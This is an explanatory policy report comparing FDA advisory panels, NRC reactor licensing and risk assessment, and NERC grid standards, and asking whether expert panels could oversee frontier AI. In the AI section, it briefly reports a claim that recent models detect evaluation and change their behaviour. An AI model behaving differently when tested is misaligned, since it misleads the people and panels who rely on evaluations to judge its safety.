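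The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, using accelerated approval on the grounds that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had not voted on that argument, and officials had told it they were not relying on amyloid in this way. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later worked with Daval on the study of panel votes.

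Forrest and colleagues recount that a congressional inquiry called the approval process "atypical" and found that the FDA and Biogen had collaborated inappropriately. They had written a joint briefing document for the committee, although the FDA's statistician disagreed with its favourable interpretation of the trial results.

Biogen first priced the drug at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took the drug. Biogen abandoned it in 2024, before finishing the trial that was supposed to confirm the benefit, and said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The committee could not prevent the approval, but it had discussed the weaknesses in the evidence publicly, so doctors and insurers could consider them when deciding whether to prescribe or cover the drug.

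### Fewer meetings and new members

The FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 the year before, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). In April 2025 the health department, which includes the FDA, fired most of the staff who knew how to run the meetings. That September George Tidmarsh, who then led the FDA's drug centre, said he didn't think panels on individual drugs were needed. But Makary, the commissioner when Tidmarsh said this, had criticised the FDA in 2022 for approving covid boosters for children without consulting its vaccine committee, calling it "a slap in the face to science", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

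No FDA advisory committee met to discuss a drug for about nine months after July 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. During that time, a senior FDA official held a press call, on condition of anonymity, to criticise an experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. The official also told reporters that advisory committees were slow and costly and that their members "do not do their homework". The complaint about cost has some basis, since Sydnexis, which makes an eye treatment, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for a meeting before the FDA cancelled it.

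The FDA went against three of its panels' seven votes (43%) in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two products that panels had opposed and rejected one that a panel had supported. Seven votes are too few to show that the FDA's attitude toward its panels changed, since a single different decision would have moved the rate by 14 percentage points.

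Two meetings in the summer of 2026 show what the FDA had been missing. In June, a panel unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, another panel decided that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its cell therapy for heart disease in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA had cancelled a panel meeting on a Capricor treatment for Duchenne in 2025 and then rejected the treatment without one. The outside experts disagreed with the agency's first response to the vaccine but supported its first response to Capricor, and in both cases the public could hear why.

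A third meeting, on peptides, went less well. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and wellness clinics promote some unapproved ones for healing injuries or building muscle. In July 2026 FDA scientists advised a committee not to let specialised pharmacies prepare any of seven peptides, because reliable human data were lacking. The committee narrowly supported six. Eight of its 14 members were recent appointees, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). Most of the eight had ties to the peptide industry, according to Michigan Public's *FDA panel supports broadening access to peptides popular on the gray market* (2026). The health department replied that the appointees had all passed the standard ethics checks.

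According to *5 Things to Know About the FDA's Peptide Reversal* (Atta, 2026), observers could remember few if any cases in which that committee had rejected a written staff recommendation. In August the FDA had not yet decided whether to accept the committee's advice. Career staff used to handle appointments, but three officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new members. The agency began a nationwide search for candidates in September (FDA, 2026).

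### A committee that the law requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has less freedom to do without its advisers. The Atomic Energy Act requires an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to advise the NRC on reactor hazards and the adequacy of proposed safety standards, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The law also requires the committee to review applications to build and operate power reactors, and makes its reports public.

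The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has up to 15 members, who serve four-year terms. They can study a reactor design for months or years, while an FDA panel usually gets a day or two with a drug. They then send the Commission a letter with their conclusions, and members who disagree can add comments. The Commission doesn't have to follow the advice, but anyone can compare its decision with the letter.

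In May 2025 an executive order directed the Commission to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the statutory minimum. The committee's reviews of permits and licences are to focus on truly novel or noteworthy issues (Federal Register, 2025). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the committee had only recently added members and expertise to deal with new reactor designs (Government Executive, 2025).

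In November 2026, the Commission announced a rule to narrow the reviews, as reported in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it. There is a good case for spending less time on repeat copies of a familiar reactor. But someone now has to decide in advance what counts as novel, and accidents can start with ordinary parts, such as the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island.

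Because a statute requires the committee, the president could shrink it by order but could not abolish it without Congress. The FDA, by contrast, could stop convening its drug panels on its own.

### Knowledge, a public record and political cover

FDA reviewers usually know a trial's data better than a panel that has read two briefing documents. Outsiders can add experience treating the disease or familiarity with an unusual trial design, but only if the agency can recruit the right people. For a cancer meeting in May 2025, a hiring freeze prevented the FDA from bringing in temporary members who knew the specific diseases, and an insider described the result to BioSpace as "absolute chaos".

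The public record of a panel's meetings may be more valuable than its advice, especially to legislators. The meetings are open by law and can reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. A member of Congress who cannot analyse a trial can still see that ten of 11 experts rejected the evidence for aducanumab, and ask the FDA why it approved the drug.

Panels also give officials political cover by letting them share the blame for an unpopular decision. Daval and colleagues note that the FDA cited favourable votes when it authorised a covid vaccine for children and when it moved to withdraw Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. Some staff thought the agency occasionally held unnecessary meetings just to get this cover. But it can also help an honest official refuse a drug that patients and its maker are lobbying for. In 2016, however, the head of the FDA's drug centre approved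 eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, against both a panel's vote and her own reviewers. She had worried that a rejection could threaten the company's survival.

A panel's approval is useful as political cover only if the panel could have said no. The peptide vote suggests that an administration can get the answer it wants by choosing the panel's members.

### Would panels suit AI?

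A regulator of frontier models would need advice on subjects from virology to computer security, and could hardly employ a leading specialist in each. A public hearing would also put companies' evidence on the record, and very little of it is public now. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates accountability as "strong" in the FDA's system for medical devices that use AI, partly because its advisory committees provide a forum for debate. However, this is one analyst's rating, and most of those devices do a narrow job such as reading medical scans.

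It is less clear what a panel on frontier models would review. A drug panel reviews trials that the company designed to answer a question agreed in advance. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make specific, testable claims. Rost adds that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so even complete test results might mislead a panel.

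A panel could still report that the evidence does not settle the question, as the aducanumab committee did. The value of that finding depends on who has the burden of proof. The regulator has a reason to refuse permission if the company must show that its model is safe, but has to let the company go ahead if the government must show that the model is dangerous.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in AI than in medicine. A cardiologist can learn a lot about heart drugs by treating patients, without working for a drug company. But most experts on frontier models have ties to the companies that build them, and may hold their shares. Excluding employees of the company under review would not be enough, because its competitors' employees might gain from a delay. Academics may depend on companies for grants or computing power, and independent evaluators need the companies' permission to test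 unreleased models.

The FDA's practice suggests a partial answer, in which company experts present their evidence and answer questions in public, but only people without a financial stake vote. Panel members would have to declare grants, free computing and their employers' funding as well as shares, because the FDA's system often missed ties through an organisation. The panel would have less first-hand experience of training frontier models than the company experts, but it could still judge whether a test supported the company's conclusion.

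### The European Union's scientific panel

Under the AI Act, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts on 1 June 2026 to advise national authorities and its own AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Members serve renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under strict independence rules, members may not have conflicts of interest with companies that provide AI systems or general-purpose models, and each must publish a declaration of interests.

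Nationality also limits the choice. The panel must include one to three experts from each member state and from each of several neighbouring countries, and at least 80% of its 60 members must come from those countries. That leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, although many of the leading AI companies are American. The pool of independent experts also seems to be small. Five of the panel's members are current or former members of one research centre in Cambridge, according to the University of Cambridge.

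Unlike an FDA committee, the panel can act without being asked. By a simple majority, it can send the AI Office a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from the company, or apply the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. Requiring only a reason to suspect, a much lower standard than proof, suits a field where proof is scarce.

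The panel needs information to form a suspicion, though, and it cannot demand any from a company itself. It can ask the Commission to request documents if a third of its members support doing so, but the AI Office may refuse. An artificialintelligenceact.eu overview from July 2026 lists no alerts, but the panel was then only five weeks old.

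## How is a reactor licensed when its worst accidents cannot be tested?

Nobody can test reactors for meltdowns the way a company tests a heart pill, by giving it to a few thousand people and counting heart attacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 for each year that the reactor runs. By the same arithmetic that limits drug trials, it would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to be reasonably confident of that from operating experience. The roughly 95 reactors in the United States would need more than 300 years to accumulate that much.

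The NRC therefore has to judge the company's argument that the plant is safe. The company describes what could go wrong, calculates how the plant would respond, and tests what it can to support the calculations. NRC engineers check the reasoning and sometimes simulate the accident themselves with their own computer models. In one series of tests, between 1978 and 1985, engineers in Idaho repeatedly cut off the cooling of a small experimental reactor called LOFT to see whether emergency water would reach the fuel in time. The results helped them correct their models, but a small reactor does not behave exactly like a full-sized one, so much still depends on calculation.

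### Accidents that a plant must survive

Since the 1960s, the case for a reactor's safety has started from a list of design-basis accidents, which the plant must withstand without releasing more than a set amount of radiation. The best known is a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Under the traditional rules, the company must show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hotter tubes react quickly with steam and turn brittle. It must also assume that other things go wrong, such as the loss of grid power and the failure of any one safety component.

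A list of accidents gives reviewers something definite to check, but a plant that can withstand every accident on the list can still suffer one that isn't listed. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor lost cooling water through a relief valve that stuck open, not through a large broken pipe. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water.

Engineers guard against gaps in the list of accidents with layers of protection, an approach they call defence in depth. Ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material. The pellets are sealed in metal tubes inside a thick steel vessel, which sits inside a containment building. Plants also have spare pumps and generators, and evacuation plans in case everything else fails. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment held and very little radiation escaped. Layers are much less useful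 if one cause can defeat several of them, and the list does not show how likely that is.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure rates of a system's parts to estimate how often the whole system will fail badly. The first large assessment of nuclear plants began in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people who examined two American plants, and the NRC published their Reactor Safety Study in 1975. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They also found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break regulators had focused on for years.

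The summary for the public was much bolder than the analysis. It rated the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors as about the same as that of a meteorite strike killing as many. After criticism of the study, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group praised the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

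The accident at Three Mile Island came about ten weeks later and did much to restore the method's reputation, because it began with a small leak and got worse through human error, much like the accidents Rasmussen's team had emphasised. In 1986 the NRC adopted general safety goals, and two years later it asked plant owners to look for weak points in their plants. Since 1995 its policy has been to use risk assessment to supplement the older rules. This allows the NRC to relax a rule that contributes little to safety, or pay more attention to a component that turns out to matter.

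### A small event tree

An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and branches at each point where a safeguard might work or fail. Take the loss of grid power. A plant needs electricity to pump cooling water even after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps producing heat. Suppose grid power fails 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. The plant has two backup generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If both fail, workers have a few hours to restore power, and in 10% of cases they don't manage it. If the generators fail independently, the yearly frequency of core damage is:

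0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0000012

That is 1.2 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. But generators often share a design, a fuel supply and a maintenance crew, so one mistake can disable both. Suppose 5% of generator failures have a shared cause. The chance that both generators fail is then 0.05 × 0.02, for the shared failures, plus (0.95 × 0.02)², for the independent ones. The total is about 0.00136 instead of 0.0004, which raises the frequency of core damage to about 4.1 per million reactor-years.

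The table shows what a third generator would add, assuming that a shared failure disables all three.

| Backup generators | Core damage per million reactor-years, independent failures | The same, with 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Three | 0.024 | 3.0 |

The third generator cuts the risk of this accident by a factor of fifty if the generators fail independently, but by only about a quarter if some failures have a shared cause. The owner might do better to put the two existing generators in separate buildings or to buy them from different manufacturers.

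The NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 equals 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. This sequence would use up about 4% of that, but the benchmark covers the total for all sequences, and a real assessment includes thousands.

Analysts have plenty of data on failures of single generators but much less on shared failures. If the shared portion were 20% instead of 5%, the result would rise from 4.1 to about 12.8. A single disaster can also both cut grid power and disable the generators, so putting these failures on separate branches of the tree is misleading. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid power and a tsunami then flooded the generators.

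Nobody can estimate the frequency of an accident that nobody has thought of. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when he set fire to the material around some cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems, because cables for supposedly separate equipment ran close together.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the cores of five large ones have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison with the NRC's benchmark is rough, since Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building and a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns. Still, the record is a reason to distrust very low estimates of accident risk. Risk assessment is more dependable for comparing two ways to improve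 a plant than for proving that the plant is safe.

### Three routes to a licence

The oldest route is Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1956. A company gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then applies for an operating licence once it has worked out the details. It can start building early, but risks finishing a plant it cannot run. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never ran commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

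Under Part 52, which the NRC introduced in 1989, a company can get one combined licence to build and operate a plant. It can also use a design or site that the NRC has already approved. Before loading fuel, it has to pass inspections and tests, agreed in advance, to show that it built what the licence describes. The process settles most disputes before construction begins, but a company that finds a problem during construction may need to amend its licence.

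Both routes were developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, and their detailed rules can fit other designs badly. Part 53, which the NRC finished in March 2026, is meant to cover any technology, according to the NRC (2026). It sets out what the plant's safety features must achieve and gives the company more choice about how to achieve it. The company still has to support its claims with some combination of analysis, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience.

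A rule from October 2026 also lets a company rely on tests and analyses from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense) has authorised. The company must explain any differences in design, site or hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

A demonstration reactor can reveal practical problems that a computer model would miss. But a few years of smooth running provide almost no evidence about accidents that should happen less than once in 10,000 years. The NRC explains that the president's order behind the rule also directs it to look only at new risks, not those the other departments have already addressed. The quality of the earlier review is therefore very important, particularly because the Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power.

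### Changing an approved plant

A reactor may run for 60 years or more, and its owner will replace pumps, rewrite procedures and install new software many times. Getting the NRC's permission for every change would take up most of the owner's and the NRC's time, but if no change needed permission, the plant could slowly become different from the one the NRC approved. Section 50.59 of the regulations, an example of change control, determines which changes need permission.

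The owner compares a proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, the document that describes the plant and its response to accidents. It needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the operating limits written into the licence, or if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Would an accident in the report become more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse?
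- Would important safety equipment become more than minimally more likely to malfunction, or a malfunction more than minimally more harmful?
- Could the change cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result?
- Would it exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
- Does it depart from the methods that the company used in its safety analysis?

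The owner answers these questions itself, keeps a record and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors check a sample. This saves a lot of work, but the company that wants the change also decides whether the change needs permission.

The owner of San Onofre, a plant in California, replaced the steam generators in both reactors and decided that most of the redesign did not need a licence amendment. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of use because tubes were vibrating and wearing against each other. The plant never restarted. The flaw came from an error in the manufacturer's computer modelling. A full review might not have caught it, but would have given NRC specialists a chance to question the design.

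### Inspectors at the plant

The NRC began stationing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme after Three Mile Island. Each site normally has at least two resident inspectors, who work there full-time and live nearby. They can walk into the control room unannounced, watch maintenance and read the plant's internal reports of problems. The NRC moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Specialists visit to inspect areas such as fire protection.

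Resident inspectors can find out things that no application would contain, such as whether workers follow procedures as the safety analysis assumes. But they can still miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the cooling water. The corrosion had been growing for years while inspectors were on site.

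NRC staff had worried about cracks in the same area and had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to the company had weighed heavily in that decision, a problem that more inspectors would not have fixed.

### Britain's safety cases

Britain relies more on the operator's own reasoning. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, Parliament passed a law in 1959 that required licences for civil reactors and led to a nuclear inspectorate. The safety reports that operators wrote for the inspectors gradually developed into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Other British industries, including offshore oil, later adopted safety cases.

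British law requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which in practice means adopting a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes principles and numerical targets but largely leaves operators to decide how to meet them. The traditional American rules set the temperature limit for fuel tubes at 2,200°F, while a British operator would have to propose a limit and defend it in a safety case. The operator must also keep that case up to date and review it thoroughly about every ten years.

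This makes it harder for an operator to excuse a weak design by saying it followed the rules. It also suits new technology that has no detailed rules yet. But the regulator needs staff who can judge an unfamiliar argument, and applicants find it harder to predict what will satisfy them. An operator that wants permission also has an incentive to write a persuasive document, and may stop looking for problems once the document is persuasive.

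Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in south-west England, is the usual example of the cost of British nuclear regulation. Its French design was already being built in France and Finland. EDF, the developer, says British requirements led to 7,000 design changes, which added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. EDF has a reason to blame regulation, since the project is years late and far over budget, but a government taskforce also concluded in 2025 that British nuclear regulation had become too complex and too risk-averse.

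American applicants also write long safety analyses, and Part 53 gives them more freedom to choose their methods, so the two systems differ less than this contrast suggests. An agency that grants that freedom needs better engineers, because its reviewers can no longer just compare a design with a detailed rule.

### Does licensing cost too much?

People who want faster licensing often cite NuScale, which designs small reactors. It spent about $500 million preparing its design for certification and submitted a roughly 12,000-page application. The NRC finished its technical review in 2020, after three and a half years, but did not formally certify the design until 2023. The NRC has traditionally charged applicants roughly $300 an hour for its staff's time, so companies pay for every extra question.

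Delaying a reactor can cause deaths, just as delaying a drug can, because coal or gas plants may run for longer and their smoke kills people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, two climate scientists, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. A regulator that considers only radiation will leave such deaths out of its calculations.

Much of the cost of nuclear plants has little to do with the NRC. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project in 2023 because the expected price of its power had risen by more than half, although the NRC had certified an earlier version of the design. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, got their licences in 2012 and were supposed to start in 2016 and 2017. They started in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the planned cost, after problems with unfinished designs, badly made parts and the main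 contractor's bankruptcy. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to safety regulation.

Companies also cause some of the delays. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, another reactor developer, because it lacked basic safety information.

Faster reviews would probably help companies with unusual designs most, since they can run out of money while they wait. But reviewers know least about those designs, so reviewing them quickly is also riskiest. Some of the harm from slow reviews can't be measured, because nobody can count the designs that engineers dropped without ever applying.

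### The overhaul since 2025

Congress had already pushed for faster licensing, most recently in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. President Trump went much further in May 2025, when he signed four executive orders on nuclear power, one of which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC says it was to propose new rules within nine months and finish them within 18. The administration wants decisions on new reactors within 18 months and aims to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

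The final rules were due on 23 November 2026. In March, NRC officials still said they would meet that deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the agency planned to publish more than a dozen of the rules between January and March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, acknowledged that the work would run "well into next year", according to Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026).

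In early December 2026 the main changes stand as follows. The planned dates come from the September schedule.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 53, for any reactor technology | Final since March 2026 |
| More flexible hearings on uncontested applications | In force since May 2026 |
| Revised fees | In force since August 2026 |
| Use of evidence from demonstration reactors | Final, October 2026 |
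| Faster hearings on contested applications | Final, October 2026 |
| Separate licensing route for microreactors | Proposed; final rule planned for January 2027 |
| New radiation protection rules | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Broad revision of reactor licensing and oversight | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |

Opponents of a reactor licence used to wait for a hearing until NRC staff had finished their technical review, and a contested case could then take years. Under the new rules, hearings will begin as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an objection, and most should finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Objectors may therefore have to argue their case before they have seen the staff's complete analysis. A November rule also narrowed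 the work of the NRC's reactor safeguards committee.

The executive order uses fees to enforce its licensing deadlines. It called for fixed caps on the hourly charges the NRC can recover, according to POWER Magazine. A cap protects applicants from an open-ended review, but it could also discourage the agency from asking further questions late in the process.

The proposal on radiation is more controversial. Current rules are based on the assumption that even a small dose adds some cancer risk, and they require plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits. The NRC would replace that duty with set dose thresholds and, in some cases, let plants average workers' doses over several years. Supporters think plants spend too much on avoiding tiny doses whose effects nobody has been able to measure reliably, although an effect too small to detect may still exist.

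The number of simultaneous changes is also a concern. The overhaul covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to Nieh that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September. Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the NRC, wrote the letter. They support more efficient rules, but asked two questions that legislators can ask without being able to check the calculations: how the agency judges that a new rule protects people as well as the old one, and what would make it restore a rule it had dropped.

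In the year after the order, the NRC issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming. The reactor must still pass a final review to get an operating licence. The NRC also finished one licence renewal in less than 12 months, its fastest ever.

Congress has now added to these changes with a broad permitting law, which the president signed on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law contains four nuclear bills, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*. A November draft (Capito, Lee and colleagues, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026) had nuclear sections on hearings, uranium enrichment, deadlines and staff pay.

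### Fewer staff and a stronger White House

The NRC is attempting all this with far fewer people. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reports a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. In the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, the NRC hired 10 people and lost 173, according to its own figures. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the losses included many senior executives and subject experts, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

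Congress had tried to prevent this with the ADVANCE Act, which gave the NRC special powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had used only the bonus power, paying 18 people a total of $335,000. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganisation and a new workforce-planning tool, which was behind schedule. Retired reviewers are hard to replace quickly because few people outside the NRC and the nuclear industry know how to check a reactor's safety analysis.

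The White House has also gained more control over the NRC. A separate order from February 2025 requires the NRC to submit its rules to the White House, which reviews the significant ones before publication. These reviews have slowed the overhaul, taking 70 days on average (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). In June 2025 the president fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, later threatened to derail bipartisan work on nuclear energy over actions including the firing and the White House reviews (Portuondo, 2026, *House Panel Approves Roster Of Nuclear Energy Bills*).

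The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, believes the orders have compromised the NRC's independence. Nieh rejects this. He told Reuters that the agency follows the administration's general policies, as other agencies do, but makes its own regulatory decisions and will spend more than 18 months reviewing a reactor if safety requires it.

An elected president has a reasonable claim to decide how much weight the country should give to cheap power or clean air. Whether a particular reactor's cooling system works is a technical question, and the orders do not let the White House decide individual licences. But commissioners who have watched a colleague lose his job may be less willing to refuse a licence. Murray and Kaptur asked Nieh for every formal dissent that NRC staff had filed over the overhaul, and for management's replies. Those documents would be better evidence of the agency's independence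 than its chairman's assurances.

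## What happens when regulators rely on industry for expertise?

The FDA and the NRC depend on companies for evidence, but they employ people who can check much of it. Other energy regulators have relied on industry more heavily, letting companies' engineers write the rules, inspect one another's plants or tell officials what counts as safe. This has worked tolerably on the American grid and fairly well in American nuclear plants since 1979, but it failed badly before the Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima disasters. It helps to ask in each case who held the knowledge, who could check it and who could punish a company that ignored it.

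### How the grid's standards are made

Utilities set up NERC, the grid's standards body, in 1968, after a blackout across the north-eastern United States. Its standards were voluntary for decades. A blackout in 2003 began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its lines and did not notice that its alarm software had failed. A joint American and Canadian investigation found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine it. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory.

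The 2005 law did so and left the drafting to industry engineers. NERC became a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under government supervision. A drafting team, mostly volunteers from power companies, writes a standard and publishes it for comment. Companies and other interested groups then vote in ten blocs, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. A standard needs about two-thirds of the weighted vote, then approval from NERC's independent trustees and finally from FERC, the federal energy regulator.

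FERC (2007) listed four possible responses to a proposed standard: approve it, approve it and order changes, ask for more information, or send it back. It approved 83 of the first batch and ordered changes to 56 of them. By law, it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, according to Mondaq's *FERC Confirms That NERC Must Comply With Its Directives Regarding Reliability Standards*. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2010) explained that FERC can order NERC to work on a problem but cannot "dictate the specific content" of the resulting standard.

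The obvious weakness is that companies vote on the rules they will have to follow. In 2010 FERC found that NERC's process could prevent it from complying with a federal order, and had already done so for a standard on the amount of power that equipment can safely carry. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an article in the *Energy Law Journal*, examines the conflict between the two bodies, in which FERC thought NERC was carrying out its orders too slowly or not at all. NERC later adopted a rule that lets its trustees override the voters when they won't approve a standard FERC has ordered.

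Companies that break an approved standard can face large fines. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before.

### Preparing power plants for the cold

In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas and neighbouring states, and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). Frozen equipment was the leading cause of the power plant failures. Engineers knew how to prevent this with insulation, heating cables and windbreaks. A similar cold spell had hit Texas in 2011, and NERC had responded with voluntary guidance.

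The binding standard took more than four and a half years to reach its current form.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | NERC files a first set of cold-weather requirements, which FERC approves in August |
| October 2022 | NERC files a standard on protecting power plants from freezing |
| February 2023 | FERC approves it and orders changes |
| February 2024 | NERC files a second version |
| June 2024 | FERC approves it and orders five more changes within nine months |
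| November and December 2024 | Two drafts of a third version fail in industry ballots |
| January 2025 | NERC's trustees use their special authority |
| April 2025 | NERC files the third version |
| September 2025 | FERC approves it, with effect from 1 October |

NERC's *EOP-012-3* (2025) gives the ballot dates, and T&D World's *NERC Files Proposed Reliability Standard EOP-012-3* (2025) reports that both drafts failed. The trustees stepped in partly to meet FERC's deadline.

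Much of the argument was about exemptions. The earlier versions let a plant's owner skip some cold-weather protection by declaring a "constraint", a term whose definition referred to "reasonable cost" and "good business practices". In June 2024, FERC approved the second version but found the definition ambiguous and wanted NERC to check every declaration. The third version lists the acceptable reasons and requires approval for each exemption. Owners still have up to 48 months to install new protection, though most plants that open from October 2027 must be able to run in extreme cold from the start.

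The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought some of the reasons for exemption were still too subjective. For example, an owner can claim an exemption if the cost would force it to close the plant early, which is hard for an outsider to verify. The group also warned that an owner might belong to the same corporate group as the grid operator that vouched for its claim. FERC found no evidence of bias and left the standard unchanged, but it ordered NERC to report on the exemptions every two years until 2034. It also brought the start date forward, because NERC's proposed schedule would have delayed the standard until January, halfway through the winter.

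Texas acted faster on its own. In June 2021, the legislature passed a law requiring power plants to prepare for winter, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The state regulator adopted a first rule that October, and inspectors visited more than 300 generating units in December. The rule was cruder, since it mostly required owners to fix what had just failed, but it was in force for the next winter. NERC's freeze protection standard was still more than a year from approval.

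The engineers' knowledge probably made NERC's standard more workable, but the industry's votes delayed it. Without FERC's repeated orders and deadlines, the standard might well have stayed weaker.

### Standards for data centres

NERC has moved faster on data centres. Data centres protect their servers by switching to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. If many switch at once, power plants produce far more electricity than customers use, which can destabilise the grid. On 22 July 2026, 3.8 gigawatts of demand disappeared in Northern Virginia, roughly the output of four large reactors. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026).

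NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, said that replies to an earlier set of recommendations had shown that power companies' procedures were generally inadequate. It listed seven "essential actions". Companies had to answer 33 questions about these actions but faced no penalty for failing to take them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

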